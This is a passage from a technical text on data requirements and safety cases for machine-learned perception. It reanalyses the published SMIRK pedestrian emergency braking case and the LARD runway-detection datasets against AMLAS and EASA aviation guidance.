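Before testing, the team sets the number of encounters and the permitted number of misses in the test plan for each condition that has its own limit. Each pedestrian appears in only one encounter, and no drive supplies more than a tenth of the encounters in any condition. If retraining uses verification encounters, the team then replaces them with new ones.

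The 10 percent limit is only an example. With ten conditions and no permitted misses, the plan needs 2,990 encounters for a 1 percent limit and 29,950 for a 0.1 percent limit. Teams usually cannot collect that many in rare conditions, and they should then make a weaker claim. Sixty encounters in dense fog without a miss support a 5 percent limit for that condition, regardless of the results in clear weather.

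### Measuring how closely test data resemble real use

Engineers can also try to measure how closely test data resemble real use, and EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, has published methods for assessing data. The simplest measure, total variation distance, compares the share of each tagged condition in the test with its share in real use. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If a test is split equally between day and night but 90 percent of real use is by day, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.4.

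Multiplying this distance by the gap in miss rate between the best and worst conditions gives the largest possible error in the overall miss rate. Here that is 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 percentage points, exactly the difference between 5.5 and 1.9 percent. The calculation assumes that the miss rate within each condition is the same in the test as on the road. A test with the correct share of night images has a distance of zero, but its result may still be badly wrong if those images came from the wrong camera.

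Quantities such as distance or speed have no natural categories. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention a metric by De Gelder and colleagues for judging whether artificial test scenarios resemble recorded ones. It builds on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must move to match the other. If every pedestrian in the test were half a metre closer than in real use, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.5 metres, and the detector would hardly be affected. The Wasserstein distance would also be 0.5 metres if the only difference from real use were that 2 percent of the pedestrians had moved from 50 metres to 25. If those were all the pedestrians at 50 metres, the test would contain nobody at the distance where the car has to decide. This average is therefore a poor substitute for counting encounters in each band of distance.

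A third approach compares the images themselves. The practitioners Babu and colleagues interviewed use CLIP, a general-purpose model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and treat images with similar numbers as near copies. A team could compare test images with images from production cars in the same way, without any tags. This works only if the features that matter to the detector also change the numbers, and a half-hidden child may occupy too little of the picture to change them.

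Little is known about whether any of these measures predicts performance in use. The best evidence concerns independence. In *AerialFusionMapNet*, the model scored 54.0 on the 283 nuScenes samples outside the training area and 54.7 on a fully separate split, so sorting samples by overlap with the training area gave a good prediction for new streets. These scores are for maps covering 60 by 30 metres, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar areas was wider on larger maps. Sahu and Carlan write that there is still no indication of how using data-quality metrics in general helps to find or reduce defects. Their own results do not settle the question, because a process that looks for images with poor scores will find lower scores whether or not those images represent the road.

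Checking a prediction would give more direct evidence. Before release, the team uses the test results to write down the miss rate it expects in each condition. It then fits laser scanners to several production cars, drives them on randomly chosen routes, and compares the detector's output with what the scanners and human reviewers find. If the team predicted a 10 percent miss rate at night and the detector misses 16 percent of 300 night encounters on the road, chance is an unlikely explanation. The night images in the test then do not represent night driving, even if every statistical distance is small, and the team should reopen the rows that depend on them.

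## A complete AMLAS safety case: the SMIRK emergency braking system

The requirements and rows so far come from many projects, but a safety case has to connect requirements, and the evidence for them, to the hazards of a single system. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and believe they were the first to apply the whole method without any of its inventors on the team. They printed the counts behind their percentages, so readers can recalculate the results, and some of the recalculated figures do not support their conclusions.

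### The six stages and their products

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages, and a problem found in one can require the team to revisit any other.

| Stage | What the team does | Main products | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | Descriptions of the system, ODD and component; allocated requirements | Two hazards from a workshop |
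| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements on the model | Machine-learning safety requirements; results of checking them | Limits on misses, false detections and position errors |
| 3. Data | Specifies, produces and checks the data | Data requirements, justification, three datasets, generation log, validation results | 20 requirements, 5,028 simulated scenarios |
| 4. Model learning | Trains models and compares them on internal test data | Model, development log, internal test results | A YOLOv5 detector |
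| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the chosen model | Verification log and results | Tests by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component inside the whole system | Operational scenarios, integration results, log of erroneous behaviour | 76 simulated test drives |

At the end of each stage, the team writes an argument by filling in a template of claims, called an argument pattern, with its own requirements, datasets and results. SMIRK's safety case has 34 products, including the templates.

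Paterson and colleagues have since changed what the last stage produces. A team now records its assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the inputs the model will receive, then checks the real platform against them and tests the integrated component according to a plan.

The data stage has five steps:

1. **Requirements.** The team derives them from the safety requirements on the model, under the four headings that Gauerhof and colleagues applied to the crossing.
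2. **Justification.** A report explains why data that met these requirements would make it possible to train a model that is safe enough, usually on the basis of expert review or statistical analysis.
3. **Generation.** The team collects, prepares and augments the three datasets, and logs its decisions. The people who gather verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep the images from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to avoid those particular failures and no others.
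4. **Validation.** The team checks all three datasets against the requirements and justifies every discrepancy.
5. **Argument.** The top claim is that the data are sufficient. It rests on two others, that the requirements are adequate (supported by the justification report) and that the data meet them (supported by validation results under each heading).

A dataset can meet every requirement on a list that omits something important, so evidence that it meets the requirements cannot make up for a weak justification of them. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that data alone can never guarantee a safe model.

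### What SMIRK has to do

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If an object is on course to collide with the car within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, which the team trained to detect only pedestrians. When YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, an anomaly detector and some plausibility rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, check the detection. If it passes, the car brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise the driver remains in control.

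The ODD is deliberately minimal. It consists of a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal but leaves the driver a chance to brake. It might also brake when it should not, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

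The system safety requirement covers both hazards, because the car must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to a requirement that the component identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision within four seconds. The "only if" leads to a requirement that it reject false detections of things that do not resemble the training data. Six performance limits make these measurable:

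- **PER-1:** it identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent.
- **PER-2:** it misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- **PER-3:** it makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- **PER-4:** in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
- **PER-5:** it places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
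- **PER-6:** it processes at least ten images a second.

Four robustness requirements add that it must work throughout the ODD and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance. PER-4 also removes the ambiguity in the crossing example, where "one frame in five" could have meant an average over a whole sequence.

The 80 metres fits the four-second warning, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. But if somebody runs towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, the gap closes at about 85 km/h and the radar raises the alarm at 94 metres, where none of the limits on accuracy, misses or false detections applies.

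### Twenty data requirements and a simulated dataset

| Heading | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| **Relevant** (7) | Roads in the ODD, seen from a vehicle; the car's own image format and camera position; no more than one pedestrian per image; pedestrians and other objects of types that may appear in the ODD |
| **Complete** (7) | All environmental factors in the ODD; all types of pedestrian; speeds from standing still to 15 km/h; all viewing angles; distances from 10 to 100 metres; different levels of occlusion; effects of known system failures |
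| **Accurate** (3) | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10 percent too large; correct labels |
| **Balanced** (3) | Fair representation by gender and by age; images with and without pedestrians |

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues and deliberately removed the word "sufficient". This is an improvement, because a dataset can clearly fail the requirement for distances from 10 to 100 metres. But none of the requirements sets a minimum number of encounters.

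For the justification, the project held a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which each reviewer searches a document alone before the group compares findings. The team then used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. As an invented example, if one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are common to both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate can't account for problems that nobody in the group would recognise, and all the reviewers came from organisations in the project.

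Scripts then generated the data in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Its catalogue supplied eight pedestrians, and each appeared in 616 scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it. Five simple shapes served as objects that should not trigger braking, with 20 scenarios each. The team kept each figure and shape in only one dataset:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man; man in business clothes; woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
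| Internal test | Casually dressed woman; man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes; boy; male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split prevents the detector from passing the test by memorizing particular figures, but it leaves no children or construction workers in the development data. The team assessed the balance over the whole collection, where one figure in eight is a child, and compared it with Swedish statistics, in which children and teenagers make up 23 percent of the population and 12 percent of pedestrian deaths. Under AMLAS, however, the development data must also meet the requirements, and they do not contain all types of pedestrian.

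Nobody in the dataset stands still, because the slowest speed in the scripts is one metre per second. But the required range of speeds starts at zero, and SMIRK must brake for a stationary person on the road. The team used the variety of box shapes as evidence for the range of speeds, since it suggests that arms and legs were in different positions. A count of encounters by speed would have shown the gap. The car with the camera is also stationary in every scenario, and no scenario simulates a system failure.

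### Detecting unfamiliar inputs at runtime

A dataset cannot contain every object that might appear in front of a car, so SMIRK also checks for unfamiliar inputs while it runs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Its anomaly detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Because the autoencoder was trained on the development data, it should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the car does not brake.

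The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a sphere changed too little of the image to stand out. The final version uses only the area inside the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. It does not check objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable, and once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it.

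The anomaly detector worked well against ghost braking. To meet PER-3, the team had set YOLOv5's confidence threshold using part of the development data, in which the only shapes were cylinders. On the verification data, which had cubes and pyramids instead, YOLOv5 alone made 330 false detections in about 158,000 images, twice the permitted rate. Adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 23, well within the limit. None of the 23 was caused by a shape, and most were badly fitting boxes around distant children, where braking would have been correct.

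The anomaly detector can only cancel a detection. It examines an image after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, so it can't recover a person YOLOv5 missed. If it rejects a real person, the car does not brake, though in SMIRK the driver can still act. Paterson and colleagues say that a system's design must include a response for when monitoring shows that a component no longer meets its requirements, such as switching to another component or mode. In a car with no driver, ignoring an unfamiliar object would rarely be the safe choice.

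### Results for each group

Engineers from another company in the project, who had not helped develop the model, ran the verification tests. The miss rates below are calculated from the published counts by dividing the misses in each group by the number of images with a pedestrian in that group. The rows for 50 metres and beyond only include distances up to 80 metres, and the other rows include all distances.

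| Group in the verification data | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 metres | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male (the construction worker) | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Female (the woman in business clothes) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child (the boy) | 6.1% | 6.4% |

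Borg and colleagues discuss two of the weak groups. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the boy occupies very few pixels. SMIRK missed him in 24 percent of images at those distances and in 0.6 percent of images within 80 metres. The team treated distances beyond 80 metres as outside the ODD and recorded the weakness in the log of erroneous behaviour, although the radar can raise the alarm at 94 metres. It also recorded the results for people partly outside the image as an expected difficulty. These misses matter because a person 10 metres ahead at the edge of the camera's view is only about four metres from the middle of the view, a distance SMIRK's fastest pedestrian can run in about a second.

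The SMIRK safety case does not discuss the construction worker. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker. All 2,546 occurred within 50 metres, where the worker, the boy and the woman each appear in an estimated 29,000 images, assuming all three acted out the same scenarios. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in nearly 9 percent of his images at that distance, more than the 7 percent that PER-2 allows. The published result of 3.2 percent passes PER-2 because it combines all three figures.

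PER-4 has a similar problem. As written, it allows more than one miss in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3 percent. YOLOv5 alone had more than one miss in 0.13 percent of sequences. Adding the anomaly detector raised this to 2.3 percent, which is within the 3 percent limit but above the written one. Isolated misses would not have raised the percentage, so many of the new misses must have occurred close together. Such runs of misses are more likely because a rejected object stays rejected.

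The results for the worker also show that the team's traceability matrix, a table that connects safety requirements with data requirements, wrongly marks PER-4 as unrelated to the data. The anomaly detector learned what is familiar from three people in ordinary clothes, and it mostly rejected the worker, who was in workwear. Clothing is the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it.

The tests of the whole system would probably not have revealed this. In the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking as soon as the radar raised the alarm, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The construction worker appeared in just four of the 25. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes. All 38 tests also passed in versions with small random changes to speeds and distances.

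### Four requirements from hazard to evidence

The next table follows one data requirement under each heading through the safety case.

| Heading | Hazard | Requirement on the component | Data requirement | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Ghost braking | PER-3 | Objects are of types that may appear in the ODD | Review of the scripts; no cube or pyramid got past the anomaly detector | Five geometric shapes stand in for everything else on a road |
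| Complete | Missed pedestrian | PER-2 | All types of pedestrian | Eight figures; 3.2% missed within 50 metres | No child or worker in the development data; worker missed in about 9% of images |
| Accurate | Missed pedestrian | PER-5 | Boxes at most 10% too large | Boxes calculated by the simulator; largest position error 12.8 cm | Covers position across the road only |
| Balanced | Missed pedestrian | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios | Fair representation by age | Comparison with Swedish statistics; 0.6% of images of the boy missed within 80 metres | One boy represents all children |

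The accuracy trace has the best evidence. The reported position errors, with a median of one centimetre, cannot include distance along the road, because an adult 80 metres away is about 19 pixels tall in SMIRK's images and one pixel of box height corresponds to roughly four metres of distance. This omission does no harm here because the radar measures distance, as the stereo camera did at the crossing.

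Labels from a simulator can have defects too. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the labelled box is much taller than it would otherwise be, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian is visible below the arm. YOLOv5 drew a sensible box around the visible part of the body, and the test counted it as a false detection.

The rows below recast the completeness and relevance requirements in the ten-field format. Both are reconstructions, since the team did not use a worksheet.

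| Field | Workwear | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-6 | COV-7 |
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data | Collect data requests |
| Defect | Development data contain nobody in workwear | Cylinders are the only objects in the development data apart from pedestrians |
| Condition | A construction worker is on the road within 50 metres | Something other than a pedestrian is on the road |
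| Effect on the detector | YOLOv5 finds the worker, but the anomaly detector often rejects him | Reports some objects as pedestrians |
| Effect on the vehicle | May brake late or not at all | Brakes for no reason unless the anomaly detector intervenes |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | A separate miss rate for each figure, with the anomaly detector switched on | False detections on objects that are absent from the development data |
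| Data requirement | Development data contain at least *N* encounters with people in each type of clothing found in the ODD; verification data show other people in the same types | Development data contain at least *N* encounters with each type of object on a list for the ODD; verification data also include types not on the list |
| Evidence | Count by type of clothing; miss rate for each type within 50 metres | Count by type of object; false detections with and without the anomaly detector |

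The catalogue has only one construction worker, so the team could not close COV-6 without losing its independent test. A team filming real roads could recruit several workers and divide them between the datasets.

COV-7 is harder to close because a simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, whereas photographs of real streets contain thousands of things that are not pedestrians. Borg and colleagues say it remains an open question how to specify such counterexamples for synthetic data. Their list of data requirements includes images without pedestrians, but that item is missing from the traceability matrix.

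### What a simulated case shows about real roads

The SMIRK safety case shows that a team can assemble all the AMLAS products, and that doing so takes a lot of work even for an empty country road in good weather. It provides very little evidence about real pedestrians. The verification data contain 202,712 images of people, but these come from 1,848 encounters with three figures on simulated country roads where almost nothing varies except the clouds. The large number of images therefore adds almost no evidence about pedestrians who differ from all three figures.

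The evidence for relevance has a similar limit. Reviewing the scripts showed that the simulator produced the scenes the team wanted, but not that those scenes resemble real roads. That is enough for a simulated car, but for a real one, Hawkins and colleagues expect a team to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these don't matter for safety. They add that the simulator might need separate approval, as some software tools do in aviation.

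One gap is in the radar, where the team gave all pedestrians the same signature and all shapes a simple spherical one. The team acknowledges that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system tests. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real systems, but not the data and deployment stages, which they think would change most.

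SMIRK has since been used mainly as evidence about AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues cite it as an encouraging independent test of the method, alongside applications to sepsis treatment advice and a wildfire alert system. They still list precise metrics for safety requirements as an open problem, along with how to justify the four data headings from a safety perspective. SMIRK's two versions of PER-4 illustrate the first problem.

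Borg and colleagues suggested several further uses for SMIRK, including attacks designed to deceive the detector, trials in other simulators, and studies of how to widen an ODD without restarting the safety case. To allow SMIRK to operate at dusk, for example, a team would have to reopen the requirement on environmental factors and generate new scenarios. It would also have to change the automated check that compares each new image's colours with those of the daytime set, and retrain the anomaly detector, which might otherwise reject pedestrians because the light is unfamiliar.

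## An aviation example: finding the runway with a camera

SMIRK's evidence about real pedestrians was weak because all of its images came from a simulator. Researchers who train runway detectors face the same problem, and they have published their data and the checks they ran on it.

A vision-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a three-stage design. A detector draws a box around the runway, another component finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry converts the corners into a position. The design comes from Daedalean, a company that has published research reports on runway guidance with EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and with its US counterpart. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023)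 point out in *LARD* that those reports disclose neither the neural networks nor the training data. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore built an open dataset, Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), which Cappi and colleagues then checked against the emerging aviation guidance.

### What the guidance asks of data

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Its goals include a framework for managing data so that training and verification datasets are correct, complete and representative.

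Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V, working down from requirements to code and then up through tests that check each level. EASA's process for learned components is a W because it has two dips. In the first, the team defines the ODD, prepares the data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second, the team converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because conversion can change the output. An independent check of the data and the learning follows. The W gets its requirements from the V for the whole system, which sits above it.

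The aviation industry's standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Cappi and colleagues worked from its drafts and applied four data quality requirements to the runway detector.

| Requirement | Meaning | What it asks of a runway dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Source suitability** | The source can supply data fit for the purpose | Do synthetic images resemble those from a camera in flight? |
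| **Completeness** | The data cover the ODD, according to stated criteria | Do the images span all the positions and airports? |
| **Representativeness** | The data cover the full range of each ODD parameter, in the specified distribution | Are distances and angles as common as the specification says? |
| **Accuracy** | Labels are faithful to reality and unambiguous | Are the runway corners in the right place? |

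The definition of representativeness treats each parameter separately, so a dataset can meet it and still lack some combinations of parameters. Suppose half of a dataset shows distant runways straight ahead, and the other half shows nearby runways off-centre. If the specification calls for half the images to show distant runways and half to show off-centre ones, both distributions match it, but no image shows a distant runway off-centre.

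EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, though it may refer to the paper in individual certification projects. EASA has also proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. Such a notice is a draft for public comment and is not binding until EASA adopts a final text. ED-324/ARP6983 was still unpublished when Cappi and colleagues wrote their paper. Because requirements can change between a draft and its final version, the trace should record which edition the team followed and whether it was in force.

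### What the MLEAP project found

EASA also commissioned research on how an applicant could show that data are complete and representative. In the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis tested existing methods. Their findings appear in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which describes them as the contractors' views and not binding on EASA.

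The contractors identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and drew on more than 80 references to choose methods to test. They began with small practice datasets, moved to larger ones, and finished with three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about speech. The contractors rejected few of them outright, but most had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate any of the fifteen factors. Experts had to interpret every result, and no method was adequate alone.

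A tool that compares two sets of runway images might detect a difference caused by haze, unfamiliar airports or steeper approaches. Each cause needs a different data requirement, but the tool's score does not identify the cause. An applicant therefore cannot demonstrate completeness by submitting a single score.

The contractors conclude that assessment should be based on both the ODD and the trained model. The team uses the ODD to decide beforehand what to collect, then uses the model's errors to find what the specification missed. SOTIF analysis combines checklists with a search of the detector's mistakes for the same reason.

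### The approach cone

Ducoffe and colleagues defined a "generic landing approach cone" to decide which images a landing could produce. It gives a range for each of six parameters. Three describe the aircraft's position by its distance from the runway, its angle above the ground and its angle to the side. The other three describe its orientation. Yaw turns the nose left or right of the runway's heading, pitch tips it up or down, and roll banks the wings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised the ranges because some of the original images showed unrealistic landings.

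| Parameter | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 to 5,556 m from the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
| Vertical angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Yaw | up to 10° either way | up to 24° beyond 2,500 m, 18.5° nearer |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | up to 10° either way | up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, 15° down to 2,500 m, 10° nearer |

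The threshold is the line where the runway begins, and the aiming point lies 300 metres beyond it. An aircraft 148 metres from the aiming point is therefore 152 metres past the threshold, so the runway's two near corners are behind the camera. But the same ODD requires the whole runway to be visible. Cappi and colleagues found no cut-off corners in the synthetic images, so the generator probably did not follow the written definition at close range. LARD 2.0 removes the contradiction by stopping 280 metres before the threshold.

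Bougacha and colleagues describe their cone as tighter, but all its ranges except the sideways angle and the near limit are wider. The wider yaw range matters in a crosswind. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second has to point about 10 degrees into a 12 metre-per-second crosswind to hold its course, and a stronger crosswind would require a yaw angle outside the 2023 range. A dataset collected to the 2023 ranges could therefore be complete for the 2023 ODD but have a coverage defect under the other.

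### What LARD contains

| Part of LARD (2023) | Images | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, synthetic | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, synthetic | 2,212 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

(Ducoffe and colleagues print 2,221 for the synthetic test images, but only 2,212 fits their total of 2,315.)

The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite images from any chosen position. The real ones come from landing videos, and people marked the runway corners by hand. The published collection has since grown to include more than 1,800 real images.

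Every airport in the original LARD has a single runway, so the dataset's 32 runways at 16 airports must count each strip once in each direction. The 14,433 training images therefore show only 16 strips, with about 900 images of each. Ducoffe and colleagues chose several hundred images per runway as a compromise, since fewer would miss unusual positions and additional ones would be nearly identical.

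The two directions of a runway also matter for keeping training and validation data independent. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, set aside whole runways for validation to avoid leakage. But unless they also kept both directions of each strip together, images of the same strip could still be in both the training and validation sets. *LARD 2.0* avoids this by splitting the data by airport. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses 11,546 images for training and 2,886 for validation, which is an 80/20 split to the nearest image. Splitting by whole runways would be unlikely to produce such an exact ratio, so images of the same runway may be in both sets and the validation scores may be too high.

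#### Checking LARD against the four requirements

To show completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in three dimensions and found that they spanned the whole cone. Dario and colleagues later found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images they started from, or 64 percent, lay inside it. The rest probably fell outside because the generator picked values from a bell curve centred on each range, and the tails of the curve extend past the range. A plot can show that points cover the whole cone without showing what share of them lie outside it.

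To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the ODD faithfully. Runway positions, box shapes and box areas matched closely. But the same generator produced both sets, so we would expect them to match even if neither resembled real landings. Recorded flight paths would be a better reference, and the generator in *LARD 2.0* accepts them.

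Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to clear daylight. They left it to future work to justify using synthetic images in place of real ones.

*LARD 2.0* is larger and more varied. It covers about 980 runways at 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports, with images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. At thirty images per runway from each source, it should have had about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. The team rejected images with badly degraded markings or camera positions inside a hillside, and had already dropped 40 airports whose satellite pictures were too poor. These filters could disproportionately remove mountain airports and worn runways, which a landing system should be able to handle. The rejected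 images should therefore be counted by terrain and by state of the markings before the dataset is considered complete.

### How small a distant runway looks

A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres), spans 45/5,556 radians, or about 0.46 degrees. Its width in pixels depends on the camera. The sample scenario in *LARD 2.0* uses images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of 512 / tan 30°, or 887 pixels. The runway is then 887 × 45 / 5,556, or about 7.2 pixels wide.

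The table repeats the calculation at other distances. The heights assume a runway 3,000 metres long and a straight approach at 3 degrees.

| Distance to threshold | Angle across the runway | Width in the image | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 0.43° | 6.7 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 4,500 m | 0.57° | 8.9 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 2,500 m | 1.0° | 16 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 2.6° | 40 pixels | 45 pixels |
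| 280 m | 9.2° | 143 pixels | 89 pixels |

If the detector first shrinks the image to 640 pixels, a common input size, the runway 6,000 metres away is only about four pixels wide, so small errors in the predicted box greatly reduce its overlap with the true box. Dario and colleagues accept a detection only if this overlap is at least 70 percent of the boxes' combined area. At 6,000 metres, a box of the right size that is one pixel too far right and one pixel too low has an overlap of 66 percent and is rejected.

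The runway appears slanted on an off-centre approach. An aircraft 6,000 metres out and 3 degrees to one side is about 314 metres from the line of the runway. The box around the runway is then 21 pixels wide instead of 7, and about three quarters of it is grass and buildings. A detector that has learned to recognise distant runways as thin upright strips may miss this one.

The apparent size also shows how uneven the sampling in *LARD 2.0* is. The generator takes ten images of each runway in each of three distance segments. Across the farthest segment, from 6,000 to 4,500 metres, the runway's width changes by a third. Across the nearest, from 2,500 to 280 metres, it changes ninefold, and only about 6 percent of that segment's images fall in its last 135 metres. Cappi and colleagues had already noticed that the original LARD contained few large boxes and warned that this could bias training.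 Distance bands should therefore grow in proportion to the distance, so that each covers a similar change in size:

> The development data include images of at least *N* runways in every combination of eight distance bands and three sideways bands (left of the approach line, near it and right of it). The distance bands cover 280 to 6,600 metres before the threshold, and each band's far edge is at most 1.5 times as far from the threshold as its near edge. The two directions of one strip count as one runway. In every image, the runway's width in pixels is within 10 percent of its width in an image from the production camera at the same distance.

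The bands extend 10 percent beyond 6,000 metres because the detector must be working when the aircraft reaches that distance. Requiring combinations closes the gap in the definition of representativeness.

### Three rows for the runway detector

Cappi and colleagues do not use a worksheet, so the rows below are a reconstruction in the ten-field format.

| Field | Distant, off-centre approaches | Inaccurate corners | Satellite pictures |
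|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-8 | LAB-5 | REP-8 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests | Construct ground truth | Collect data |
| Defect | Development data contain few runways seen from beyond 4,500 metres and from one side | The recorded corner coordinates do not match the runway in the images | All development images and 96 percent of test images come from satellite pictures |
| Condition | The aircraft is 6,000 metres out and 300 metres to one side | The system calculates distance from the runway's corners | Any approach through a real camera |
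| Effect on the detector | Misses a runway that appears as a thin slanted strip | Learns to place corners too far apart, too close together or to one side | May miss real runways, and the test overstates how well it finds them |
| Effect on the aircraft | Guidance starts late, or the crew abandons the approach | Guidance follows a wrong position | Guidance fails or misleads, although the test passed |
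| Severity | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | Separate miss rates for each combination of bands | Comparison of a sample of corners with surveyed positions, in each image source | Filmed approaches, each paired with a synthetic image from the same position |
| Data requirement | The distance requirement above | Each corner is within 0.45 metres of its true position across the runway | Verification data include approaches filmed with the production camera at *N* or more airports that are absent from the development data |
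| Evidence | Count of runways by combination; miss rate for each | Largest and average corner error for each source; position error in flight tests | Count of airports; miss rate on filmed approaches alone |

COV-8 is less severe than a missed pedestrian because the aircraft is still about 85 seconds from the threshold at 70 metres per second. The crew can use another landing aid or go around if the system reports that it has found no runway. A wrong position is more dangerous because it looks like normal guidance.

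#### Why corner errors matter

Cappi and colleagues judged LARD's labels accurate because software projects each runway's corners into the image, which avoids the imprecision of hand-drawn boxes. But the labels can only be as accurate as the runway coordinates, and Bougacha and colleagues found that the public runway database they started from was usually wrong by a few metres. Coordinates that were correct for one image source were often wrong for another, because map providers align their images and ground heights differently.

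A wrong coordinate causes an error in the same direction in every image of the runway. Suppose one corner is 3 metres too far out, so the labels show a 45-metre runway as 48 metres wide. A system that infers distance from the width would place the aircraft about 6 percent too close, or 375 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres. If both corners are 3 metres too far to the left, the calculated position is 3 metres off at every distance, including just before touchdown.

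The limit in LAB-5 assumes that the designers allow labels to contribute at most 2 percent to the distance error. Two percent of 45 metres is 0.9 metres, or 0.45 metres for each corner. The limit has to be in metres because a fixed number of pixels covers fewer metres as the aircraft gets closer. An error of 0.9 metres is 0.13 pixels at 6,000 metres and nearly 3 pixels at 280 metres.

To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above each threshold, looking straight down, and discarded runways whose markings were unclear. They labelled the "piano", the row of stripes at the threshold, in 500 images and trained a detector to find it in the rest. They then converted the lower corners of each detected box to map coordinates and used them as the runway's corners. This works for every source, but the stripes on many runways stop short of the runway's edge. If the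 boxes followed stripes that ended 3 metres inside each edge, a 45-metre runway would come out 39 metres wide. Running the same detector again would repeat such an error, but checking against the surveyed sample in LAB-5 would reveal it.

#### Showing that synthetic images are good enough

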